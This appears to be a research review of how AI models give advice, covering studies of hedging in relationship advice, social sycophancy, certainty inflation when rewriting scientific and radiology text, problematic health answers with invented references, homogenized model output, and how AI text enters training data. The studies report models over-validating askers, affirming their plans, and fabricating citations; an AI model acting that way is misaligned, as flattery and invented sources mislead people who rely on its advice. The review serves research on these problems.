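On the high-consensus posts the models averaged 0.46, about half the human score. Van Nuenen interprets this as a limit on how directive the models will be, however clear the case, because the gap widened as agreement on the forum grew. The figures also fit a milder reading, because all four models moved towards leaving on the clearer cases by roughly the same proportion as the commenters. Their average was therefore about half the human score on both sets of posts. Selecting threads for words about leaving also makes a high human score on those threads almost certain. The models' caution was not entirely generic, but they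 were far less directive than the forum on both sets.

The difference can matter a lot to the person asking. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her that she did not need his permission to live her life, and advised her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano described "a really challenging dynamic" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling. If her account is accurate, following the model's advice would mean negotiating with the man who is monitoring her.

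Two people checked the word lists by comparing 50 pairs of human and AI replies. When both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which reply was more certain in 24 of 25 cases, and on which favoured leaving in all 20. The lists therefore seem to get the direction right, but they are too crude for judging a single reply. For example, "communicate" counts as a staying word even when the advice is to communicate an exit plan to a friend.

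A bigger limitation is that all four models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models might answer differently. The four models' replies also differed. DeepSeek's reply to a woman whose boyfriend treated her as a servant included the word "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano's had seven numbered subsections. In a further test on 500 posts, van Nuenen prompted the models to reply as forum commenters would. This closed 48 percent of the gap in hedging and 38 percent of the gap in advice to leave, although the replies also became more validating. Some of the hesitancy is therefore a default that a prompt can change, so a site owner who wants blunter articles can ask for them.

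Readers don't necessarily prefer blunter advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for people struggling with self-discipline. For each post they assembled four replies: the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching, counselling and human resources, and weren't told the source of each reply.

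The raters ranked both models' replies clearly above both human comments, and the gap grew when they ranked by likely benefit over the next few months. They preferred the AI replies even though they judged them to be AI-written far more often than the human comments. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality, though raters found GPT-5 a little less eager to please.

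Length may explain part of the preference. On 25 of the posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words, compared with 113 for the top-voted comments, so raters may have been rewarding thoroughness. The ratings of long-term benefit are also predictions, since nobody followed the advice for months to test it. And advising someone who can't stick to a study schedule rarely requires judging an absent partner, so the models' success on this forum does not show that they give good advice about a controlling husband.

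### Validation, indirectness and framing

Many studies of AI advice borrow their measures from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around the sociological idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model counts as socially sycophantic if it protects the asker's face more than people do. Another language model marks whether each reply shows each of three behaviours. The researchers applied these tests to 11 models and to human answers on 3,027 open-ended advice questions.

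| Measure | A reply counts if it | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | affirms the asker's feelings or point of view | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | hedges or offers vague suggestions instead of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | accepts the assumptions in the question without probing them | 88% | 60% |

A model's score is its rate minus the human rate, so the average score for indirectness is 63 percentage points. A score of zero would mean that a model behaves like the people in the sample, which is not necessarily ideal. Cheng and colleagues leave open how a model should behave, and note that indirect advice is polite in some cultures and unclear in others.

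A married woman of 32 with a baby asked how to become more confident when making friends. One person recommended a mother-and-baby group, where she would at least have something in common with the others. DeepSeek began by telling her that her feelings were "completely normal". This counts as validation, but it does her no obvious harm, and a model could follow it with the same suggestion.

Later researchers have found problems with the scoring. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, reports that the validation scorer flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. Replies written to be cold enough to pass all three scorers mostly failed *FIGS*'s own test of whether the validation suited the case. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* reports that the scorer sometimes counted sympathy for someone else as sympathy for the asker. The researchers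 reworded the instructions to prevent this, and narrowed indirectness to advice presented as an optional suggestion rather than a verdict or command.

Much of the evidence that models are unusually validating also depends on which humans they are compared with. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that earlier comparisons relied heavily on Reddit, where arguing is normal. They instead had participants discuss a real decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. Each advice seeker had entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide how much of it to give to a malaria charity if they won.

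In this setting, the newer AI model gave more definite advice than the human advisers. It suggested a specific amount in 63.9 percent of conversations, compared with 33.3 percent for the humans, and it gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. But it was still more agreeable, affirming what the person planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the humans.

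Advice can name an exact figure and still mostly reflect what the asker was already inclined to do. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split £97, it gave the full amount to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggested donations averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the people it was talking to.

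The human advisers may have been less committed than a friend would be. They wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the model, and more than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. Splitting a possible prize is also much easier to advise on than leaving a marriage. The experiment shows that AI advice is not always hesitant about action. But the model, the task and the human comparison all differ from those in the Reddit study, so we can't tell which of them explains the different results.

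### When holding back is right

An adviser who has heard only one side of a quarrel has good reason to withhold a verdict. The person asking may have left something out, may be unable to afford to leave, or may have nowhere safe to go. Van Nuenen criticizes the forum on these grounds, because its commenters can't check what a poster omitted and rarely learn how their advice turned out. Hundreds of votes for "leave" don't supply the missing information, because all the voters have read the same account.

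Forum commenters may also agree most about the kinds of stories they have seen many times, which aren't necessarily the most serious ones. Posts about controlling behaviour made up 28 percent of the high-consensus cases but only 8 percent of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences were underrepresented. Forum consensus is therefore not a standard of good advice, and a model that doesn't match it may sometimes give the better answer.

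Models also should not sound certain about who is at fault in a dispute, because their verdicts can change with how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how four models assigned blame in 2,939 disputes posted to a Reddit forum when the wording changed but the underlying conflict did not. Minor edits, such as a different location or an irrelevant extra sentence, changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, which is little more than the models' normal variation between runs. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent, though these retellings also removed the forum's characteristic language, so perspective may not account for the whole effect.

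Cheng and colleagues gave models both sides of the same conflict, and in 48 percent of cases the models told each party that they were not in the wrong. In those cases, a confident verdict would tell the asker little about who was at fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that work, warned that making models more direct could backfire when the recommendation is wrong.

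This doesn't justify every kind of caution. An adviser who is missing an important fact can ask for it, or explain how the answer depends on it: "If he has ever threatened you, don't raise this with him alone." That sentence is conditional but gives clear direction, unlike "every relationship is different". The model could have advised the woman whose husband timed her shopping on contacting a domestic abuse service and planning safely, without deciding from one post that she must leave. It would be hard to distinguish such careful advice from empty hedging using most of the measures above, because they count words or assign a yes or no to the whole reply.

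### Sounding sure about facts

A text is too sure of its facts when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, which makes it poorly calibrated. Suppose two health sites each make 100 factual statements, 80 of them true, and each adds "may" or "possibly" to 25 of the 100.

| | Plain statements that are true | Hedged statements that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 72 of 75 (96%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Site B | 60 of 75 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

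Sites A and B are equally accurate and hedge equally often. Readers can use site A's hedges to decide which statements to check, but on site B, hedged statements are no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. Readers who expect a plain statement to be right about 95 percent of the time will be correct about site A but will overestimate the accuracy of site B's plain statements by 15 percentage points. A researcher can't distinguish the sites just by counting hedges, and also has to check the facts or find some other measure of how much doubt is warranted.

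Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, took the second approach and started from sentences whose writers had already chosen how much doubt to express. They had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them as newspaper reports. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without labels showing which was which.

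The 129 human annotators in the validation study agreed only weakly on such judgements, but the model's ratings followed their average more closely than a typical annotator's did. The model is therefore reasonable for measuring trends over many sentences, though unreliable for judging any particular sentence.

The rewriting often changed how certain a claim sounded. Depending on the model, 44 to 75 percent of newspaper versions of scientific findings differed in certainty from the original, as did 12.5 to 27 percent of simplified radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. For example, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but the paraphrase stated it as the cause, so a patient who read only the paraphrase would think they had been diagnosed with it.

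Human journalists change certainty too, but the same judge found a difference in only 23.9 percent of human-written news versions of these findings. This comparison is rough because the journalists may have had more context. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 percent of the findings it rewrote as news, a lower share than the smaller Claude models. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1 percent, slightly more than the smallest model in its family, but about two-thirds of its changes made the claim sound less certain. Most of the models tested, though not all, inflated certainty.

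Repeated rewriting can raise certainty further. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty to two others, about keeping the meaning and not inventing content, roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40 percent of the rewrites still raised or lowered the certainty.

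Belem and colleagues distinguish certainty from calibration, since an original sentence might be too cautious and a firmer version closer to the truth. But a model that receives only the sentence has no new evidence about the patient or the experiment, so any certainty it adds is unjustified, even if the claim turns out to be correct.

The hedges that models add themselves are not much more informative. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's real confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often the other answers contradicted the first. They then checked whether a phrase such as "I think" matched the same level of confidence each time, whatever the phrase might mean to a human reader.

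Within one set of questions the link was fairly stable, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was weaker for every model when the researchers applied confidence levels learned on one set of questions to another. Most models ranked their expressions fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Removing unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader might therefore learn something from seeing that a model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "perhaps".

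The study instructed the models to use such expressions when they were uncertain, so it tested whether they could do so consistently when asked, not how often they hedge unprompted. Agreement among a model's repeated answers also measures its confidence rather than their accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) separates real hedges from "performed hesitancy". A real hedge ties the doubt to something, as in "some studies suggest", or limits the claim with "may". Performed hesitancy sounds thoughtful without identifying what is uncertain or why. Bakhshi compared 150 human essays from before ChatGPT with 75 that four models wrote on similar topics. Performed hesitancy appeared about 11 times per 100 sentences in the AI essays and about 6 times in both the experts' and the non-experts' essays. Real hedges were more common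 in the AI essays than in the non-experts', but less common than in the experts'.

So the AI essays had real hedges, but they also had extra, empty ones. Twenty-four percent of them ended on an unresolved question, compared with 2.7 percent of the expert essays. These differences would help explain why one reader can find a text evasive while another finds it overconfident, but the evidence is thin. A language model may have done the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check the labels against human coders. The prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which could have changed how hesitant their essays were.

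### Health answers

Researchers can check health advice against medical evidence. In February 2025, an audit published in BMJ Open asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that reviewers judged 30 percent of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions.

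That result comes from chatbots that are now nearly two years old. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, so ordinary health questions might not have produced bad answers half the time. Open-ended questions produced more of the highly problematic answers than questions with a fixed set of responses, which is a concern for published advice because an article is closer to an open-ended answer.

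Newer models have done better in at least one narrower test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) examined 44 answers about a wrist cartilage injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reviewers found none in the 11 answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or the 11 from Perplexity, and they judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. The questions covered one injury and were not designed to provoke errors, so comparing these results with the BMJ Open audit can't show how much models have improved.

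References still create false certainty, because a citation makes a claim look checked. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) reports that between 18.2 and 50 percent of ChatGPT-5.2's references on this skin condition were invented, depending on the group of questions. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the range was 10 to 58.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions, so readers have less to check but also get less false reassurance.

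Chatbots now rarely include disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model it tested, and in 0.97 percent of answers from 2025 models. The decline was uneven across companies, and the later Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2 percent of its answers.

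Losing a disclaimer matters less if it did little to protect readers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined answers from early chatbots that had been classed as supporting false health claims. Between 25 and 32 percent of those from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot also included advice to consult a medical professional. On closer reading, many of the ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers took no clear position on the claim, so even these early systems could be both vague and misleading.

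### From chatbot replies to published pages

Most of these studies tested replies to someone who had asked a question, whereas a web article doesn't answer a particular person. It can address an imagined reader's feelings, but it can't take one person's side in a quarrel or adapt to their plans over several messages, so the rates of validation and framing found in chat can't be used as estimates for articles. Readers also can't supply missing facts, and their situations will vary widely. Some caution about recommending action is therefore more appropriate in an article than in a conversation, provided the article explains which circumstances change the advice.

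The findings on rewriting apply more directly to the web, because a site owner who feeds existing articles to a model and publishes the result is doing much what the researchers did. When Belem and colleagues had the five models rewrite and summarise 500 whole academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims they kept. That share is smaller than for single sentences, but the changes were more one-sided, with increases in certainty 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers validated this document-level measure against human judgement less thoroughly than the sentence-level one. If one site's rewrite becomes the next site's source, the increase might build up as it did in the radiology paraphrases, though nobody has tracked health claims across real websites.

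AI editing can also change advice that a person wrote. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model find gaps in top-voted Reddit comments and fill them with small edits that preserved the writer's message. The edited comments averaged 317 words, almost three times the length of the originals. A new group of 49 raters most often ranked them best overall, ahead of edited GPT-4o replies. Readers may well welcome such editing, but the model writes the added material, so a page under a human author's name could reflect the model's habits of advice as well as the author's.

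How cautious a page sounds also depends on its age. Health text generated in 2023 and still online may have disclaimers that newer models omit, so a crawl made today would mix cautious and less cautious text from several generations of models. The publisher's instructions matter too, since the same model can write a careful leaflet for a clinic and a confident sales page for a supplement. The chatbot results apply most directly when someone pastes a reply into a forum thread, and the studies of Reddit comments suggest that this was still uncommon, at least for models whose text the detectors could recognise.

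## Do AI models all give the same advice?

If each model had its own habits of advice, those habits would partly cancel out once the models' text mixed on the web. Pages from a model that tends to advise people to leave would offset pages from one that tends to advise them to stay. Habits that most models share would instead add up, and would appear more often in the next model's training data. The suspected loop is therefore more worrying the more alike the models are.

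Two replies can be alike in their wording, in what they recommend or in the values behind the recommendation. Two replies that open with "Your wellbeing comes first" could give a burnt-out worker different advice, one to resign and the other to stay and ask for fewer hours. Two others might both recommend resigning, one because health matters more than money and the other because the employer broke a promise. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes a similar division between language, perspective and reasoning, and argues that models narrow all three.

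The evidence that AI models give similar advice is strongest for wording. In the few tests that come close to advice, models also choose from a narrower range of recommendations than people do, and one study of forum dilemmas found that they draw on a narrower range of values. But nobody appears to have asked many models and a matched group of people the same ordinary advice questions and counted what each recommended.

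### Two ways to measure sameness

Most studies start with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors representing two texts point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. To score a set of replies, researchers average the similarity over every possible pair, which for fifty replies means 1,225 pairs.

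This method takes little compute and needs no human labels, but its score mixes subject, style and content. "Resign now" and "don't resign yet" are opposite advice, but they may score as similar because they concern the same job and use nearly the same words.

The other approach is to sort the replies by what they recommend and calculate how varied the recommendations are. If pᵢ is the share of replies that recommend option i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and exp(H) is the effective number of options. Suppose people asked the burnout question split 40/30/20/10 between negotiating a lighter workload, finding another job first, taking sick leave and resigning. Then H is 1.28 and exp(H) is 3.6, so their advice is nearly as varied as if four options were equally popular. If 90 percent of a model's replies recommend negotiating and 10 percent recommend sick leave, the entropy is 0.33 and the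 effective number of options is only 1.4.

The amount of variety depends on which models' replies are pooled. If one model's replies are 90 percent "negotiate" and 10 percent "take sick leave", and a second model's are the reverse, each model has 1.4 effective options, but an equal mix of their replies has 2.0. A person who always asks the same model therefore sees little variety, while a web that contains text from both models has more.

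Neither measure has an ideal value. When the question is the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, for example, the effective number of answers should be one. Scores become informative when compared with a baseline, preferably people's answers to the same questions.

### Repetition within and across models

The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 questions that real users had put to a chatbot and that have more than one good answer. One user planned to marry his girlfriend in about a year and asked whether it was fair for him to help pay for the house she was buying. Questions like his are a small part of the collection. Only 4.1 percent ask for personal advice and 2.2 percent for help with a decision, though 23.5 percent ask how to develop a skill.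 Most, 58 percent, ask for creative content. (A question can belong to several categories.)

The team chose 100 of these questions and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

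Answers varied only slightly more when questions were more open. Average similarity was 0.800 for questions that at least one human rater thought had over 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Jiang and colleagues did not establish whether the similarity comes from shared web data, post-training, or training on other models' output.

Two answers to the same question can score above 0.8 even when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer that range only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, using the Jiang team's data. It covers pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief.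 These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8.

Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because the full set of same-question pairs in the original study passed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did. Newer models have not obviously improved. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write metaphors on 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805.

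A direct count of ideas found that 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors for time included a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but that figure depends on replies that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, it was 1.9. The same problem would arise with advice. A model that lists six ways to deal with burnout scores well on variety, but people who need a single recommendation might all get the same one.

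Nobody knows how much of this similarity is unique to models, since people also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the questions through a crowdsourcing site, but did not use them because they suspected that most came from AI.

When the team told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings spread out a great deal and the most common idea became somewhat less common. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. A site owner who asks for "original" articles may therefore get fresher wording with much the same content.

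### Sameness among web pages

Those experiments measured replies that may never have been published. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied published web pages in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one page per site. They ran the commercial version of the Pangram detector on each page's longest paragraph, provided it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

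The team then tested six common beliefs about AI text. For each one, it calculated a monthly average and checked whether that average rose or fell with the month's AI score, which combines AI-generated and AI-assisted text. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

| Monthly measure | Correlation with AI score | p-value |
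|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links to other pages per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Repetitiveness, judged by file compression | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Similarity in style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two results are statistically significant. Comparing the pages directly produced similar results. AI-written pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were (0.0701 against 0.0526), and their average score for positive sentiment was 107 percent higher (0.7042 against 0.3400).

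Both similarity scores are tiny because the pages cover unrelated subjects. The gap between the scores could mean that AI-written pages make the same points, or that they cover fewer subjects, for example because businesses publish many of them to sell similar things. Commercial pages tend to be cheerful whoever writes them, so the difference in tone could also arise because more of the AI-written pages are commercial. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare human-written and AI-written pages on one subject, such as insomnia.

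The monthly correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The AI share rose through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily on the web between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with it. With only 33 data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In a survey of American adults by Dolezal and colleagues, 83 percent leaned towards agreeing that AI is replacing individual writing styles with a uniform voice, and 75 percent that it is making false information more common. The team found no significant evidence for either effect.

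The style measure compares which three-character sequences two texts contain, so it would pick up shared vocabulary but would probably miss a shared habit of opening with sympathy and closing with "every situation is different". For accuracy, a model extracted up to five factual claims per page, and 50 people checked them against reliable sources. This catches a wrong date or statistic, but it could miss the problem with a page that recommends a supplement without saying who should avoid it, because that page may contain no false claims.

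The study also uses only one paragraph from each page, so it misses much of what makes up an advice norm. If an article lists several options and ends by telling readers to see a doctor, its longest paragraph may include neither the list nor the referral. The study supports the view that AI-written pages are more alike and more upbeat than other pages, but it can't show whether they give the same advice.

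### Feedback on school essays

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on students' essays. These are the nearest parallel to advice, because each comment tells a writer what to do next and there are many defensible things to say. The study has an unusually good human comparison, with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced American teachers on 448 essays. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, commented on the same essays, and the researchers removed inaccurate or irrelevant comments before comparing the two groups.

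| Kind of comment | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a command | 47% | 73% |
| Asks for a mechanical fix, such as a spelling | 48% | 73% |
| Supplies a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Asks the student to write more | 18% | 28% |

One comment can count in several rows. The models made the kinds of comment that were common among teachers even more often than teachers did, and the uncommon kinds even less often. They seldom asked an open question or described a reader's reaction ("I'm getting lost here"), and they gave students fewer prompts to connect ideas across the essay or judge their own writing. The same happened with mathematics problems. Plain computation made up 49 percent of the problems in a published curriculum and 81 percent of those the models wrote.

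A single "fix this sentence" comment does a student no harm, but if nearly every comment is like that, the student gets little practice in working out the essay's main point, even though each comment is correct.

Efforts to increase variety mostly changed the wording. Tan and colleagues had models produce 20 different responses at once, which widened their vocabulary. But commands fell by only 8 percent and mechanical fixes by 9 percent, and both stayed well above the teachers' level. Two small models trained on teachers' comments overused questions, which appeared in 41.5 percent of the models' comments, compared with 27 percent of the teachers'. The models also relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?"

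Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, sorted the comments into types. Its labels matched human judgement in more than 90 percent of a sample, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The prompt may explain a small part of them, because a request for comments that would help the student revise could favour instructions over questions.

Models don't always exaggerate what people in a field already do. Commenters on the relationship forum that van Nuenen studied commonly gave blunt directives, but the models used far fewer of them. In both studies, the models used a narrower set of moves than the people they were compared with.

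### Recommendations, verdicts and values

Agreement between models is easier to test when the answer is a number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models what would be reasonable in 25 situations with a legal side, such as how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone or how long a non-compete agreement should bind a former employee. Each model answered every question 20 times. The study also asked 500 people about the same situations, with about half giving the reasonable amount and the rest giving the ideal amount.

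The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, and on most of those the models' answers varied less. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. When asked how long a child can stay home alone, people typically differed from the human median by two hours, while at least half of the models' answers were identical. Models varied more than people on some questions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation.

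AI models can agree because they have learned the same accurate information. Some landlord laws set the notice period at 24 hours, and a model that repeats the rule is helpful. But models can also give similar answers that consistently differ from what people think. Their median answer for the length of a non-compete agreement was 12 months, compared with 6 for the human participants. An employee who asks several chatbots about a 12-month clause might take their agreement as independent confirmation that it is normal, when the models may all have learned it from similar text.

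These questions are still fairly different from ordinary requests for advice. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without reasoning, which ruled out answers such as "it depends on the child."

The main evidence that models give different advice comes from moral disputes. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven models assign blame in more than 10,000 conflicts that people had posted to Reddit. Agreement between models was low, and because each model was moderately consistent with itself, random variation can't explain all of the disagreement. Someone who asks two chatbots whether they were wrong to skip a sister's wedding might well get different verdicts. These models are now old, and newer ones may agree more or less. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models give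 the same advice.

AI models can write very similar replies and still often disagree about who is at fault. A similarity score covers the whole reply, most of which may be sympathy, a summary of the dispute and suggestions for talking it over. The verdict takes up only a few words, so two models could write nearly the same four paragraphs and blame different people in the last line.

Models can also reach different verdicts while drawing on the same few values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and model judgements, each with a short explanation, on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the values that models mentioned, but only 35.2 percent of those that people mentioned. Labelling can create part of such a gap, since counting "honesty" and "telling the truth" as separate values would make people look more varied than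 they are, but it would take a great deal of such double counting to explain a difference of 46 percentage points. This is one study, and a person who cites an unusual value may still give the usual advice.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also found that several models taken together came close to the human consensus. If the same were true of published advice, a web with text from many models could be more balanced than any one model's output. But combining models only cancels the habits on which they differ. The four models that van Nuenen compared with the relationship forum all favoured leaving less than the commenters did, though to quite different degrees, so no mixture of the four would have matched the forum.

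## By what routes does AI-written advice reach the training data of later models?

Models' shared habits can build up over generations only if text that carries them gets into training sets. Some of it gets in by accident, when developers collect web pages that a model wrote or that people wrote after talking to one. Developers also add AI-written text on purpose.

### From a web page to a training set

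Suppose a supplement shop publishes a model-written article called "Ten ways to sleep better." Common Crawl saves the page's code without opening it in a browser, so it captures little text from pages that load their text with scripts, as He and Govindan note. It captures an ordinary blog article in full. An extraction program then keeps the main text and discards menus and footers.

The next step applies rules about language, length and repetition. The rules for Dolma, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI, are typical. They delete lines that don't end in punctuation, then reject pages that are highly repetitive, contain few common English words or consist largely of bullet points. The sleep article would probably lose its ten headings but keep its paragraphs, including the final advice to see a doctor.

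These rules remove many pages. Of 50.3 million Common Crawl pages that He and Govindan processed, 32 percent had at least 200 tokens of English text, and 27 percent also passed Dolma's rules. But the rules target thin or garbled text, so fluent AI text can pass. After this filtering, AI text still dominated at least 7.3 percent of the sites with enough pages left to judge, in a sample that went back to 2020.

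Developers also remove near-duplicates, often with a method called MinHash. It splits each page into overlapping runs of words, say five words long, and estimates how many of the runs two pages share. If A and B are the two sets of runs, their similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

FineWeb is an open training set from the AI company Hugging Face, and its MinHash settings catch about 77 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.75. If a rival shop has a model reword the sleep article by changing only every tenth word, each changed word breaks five runs, so half of the original runs survive. The two pages then share half their runs, which makes J about one-third, and the same settings would catch roughly one such pair in 500. A thorough paraphrase shares almost no runs with its source. MinHash therefore removes copies of the article but leaves fifty articles that give the same ten tips in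 different words.

Content farms produce this kind of text. To imitate them, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) took ten web pages for each of 1,000 search queries and had GPT-5-nano combine random selections of them into 20 new articles per query. FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stays online can enter the dataset again from a later crawl.

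Some pipelines add semantic deduplication, which compares embeddings instead of runs of words and can catch paraphrases. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, joined human and AI-written YouTube comments into longer documents and ran them through a pipeline that included this step. Human comments survived best, along with AI comments from many models that the team had steered towards different themes. The pipeline removed more of the less varied AI comments. It might also remove some of the repetitive advice from a single model, though YouTube comments are quite different from articles about sleep.

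### How quality classifiers score AI-written text

The last step is usually a quality classifier, a small program that scores every page so that developers can keep the best ones. Its makers train it on examples of good text or on ratings of text. For several well-known classifiers, a language model produced those examples or ratings.

FineWeb's developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings and used it to select FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that they told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

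DCLM, another open training set, uses a classifier that separates chosen reference texts from ordinary web pages (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). According to *Gaperon* (2025), the reference texts are AI-generated instructions and answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, plus popular posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier whose 200,000 examples of good text included 190,000 written by AI, some of them WikiHow-style articles. If this classifier learned what its makers intended, an AI-written how-to guide should score well with it.

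Developers have used these classifiers to select training data for real models. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that a mix of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM worked well as the English web text for a small language model. Researchers were still adapting both classifiers to other languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026).

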